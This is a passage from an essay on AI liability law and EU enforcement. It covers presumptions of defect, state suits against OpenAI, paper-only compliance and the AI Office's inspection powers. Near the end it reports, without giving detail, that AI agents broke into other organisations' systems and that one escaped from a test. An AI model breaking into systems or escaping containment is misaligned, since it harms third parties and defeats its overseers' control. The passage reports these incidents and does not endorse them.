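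The main obstacle for victims has been proving their case. Fernández Llorca and colleagues examined cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education. They concentrated on the difficulties that remain even if the company hands over its documents, training data and logs. An expert still has to work out whether a fault in the model caused the injury. The researchers recommended easing the burden of proof.

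Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that a defect is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. The maker therefore bears much of the burden of opacity, whether the cause is secrecy or complexity. This fits Kroll's view that those who choose an opaque system should be held responsible for it, and it doesn't depend on his stronger claim that good records would make the system understandable.

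A breach of mandatory safety rules can lead to the same presumption. Once Article 13 applies, a victim may therefore be able to use faulty instructions as evidence of a defect.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

American courts are considering how companies present chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over the design of its app. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, which Florida had sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

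OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

The dispute shows why it matters where a company puts a warning. OpenAI's system cards describe many ways its models fail. The company could cite them as evidence of openness, but the states could use them to argue that it knew about the dangers. A parent deciding whether a child may use ChatGPT is much more likely to have seen the app and its advertising than a system card. A court would have to consider what an ordinary customer could reasonably have understood from the app, the advertising and the system cards together.

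### Can makers comply on paper only?

A company can produce every required document without making its product safer. The Nimrod aircraft had a completed safety case when it caught fire. The Knight Institute's *Transparency’s AI Problem* makes a related criticism of work by Kroll and others, which defines accountability as showing why a system has certain features and how those features serve a policy. It argues that developers can meet this standard by explaining their procedures while the public learns very little and has no say in whether to use the system.

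One of its examples is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. NASA received dozens of requests for records under freedom of information law, but the law did not cover records held by the private contractor with major responsibility for the shuttle. The essay recommends that governments make openness a condition of their contracts with AI suppliers. The EU's rules also limit public access, since authorities must keep the documents they obtain under Article 53 confidential.

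Record-keeping can also change the work that people record. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners for *Accountability Capture* and found tension between what their organisations needed from records and what outsiders required, as well as resistance to the new practices from some employees. An engineer who expects a hostile lawyer to read her notes may write down fewer doubts, and a company may avoid a test if a bad result could later count against it. Liability law limits the temptation to avoid tests, because it covers risks that a maker should have foreseen as well as those it knew about, but it does less to address doubts that go unrecorded.

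Regulators can respond by checking documents against the product. The West Virginia researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars on the road, and the European Commission can now run its own evaluations of general-purpose models. It can also restrict their sale and fine a maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

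For some AI systems, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the Omnibus allows the AI Office to enter business premises, copy records and question staff. The Office can also order a company to keep documents or give access to a system, and can fine the company for misleading answers. An inspector who talks to the engineers may find out whether anyone used a risk assessment or whether someone wrote it just before the inspection.

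The AI Office sent its first formal written requests for information to makers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, reports that the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. The office had judged the documents the two companies volunteered to be insufficient.

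Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research or development before they reach the market, and OpenAI's agent had escaped from a test. Zhang argues that this leaves a gap in the law, and notes that an Illinois law covers development as well as release. But she finds that even in the American state laws, the main duties to disclose begin with release.

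Users of the documents can also help enforce the rules. According to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), firms that build on a model can complain to the AI Office about its documentation, and whistleblowers have a separate channel. The firm making the hospital's letter-writing tool could complain if it received the model's parameter count but no useful account of its limitations. National authorities would have to check the lung-scan network's instructions, because the AI Office's powers over systems don't extend to medical devices. The 27 member states were due to tell the Commission by August 2025 which national office would serve as their contact point, but only eight had done so by March 2026.
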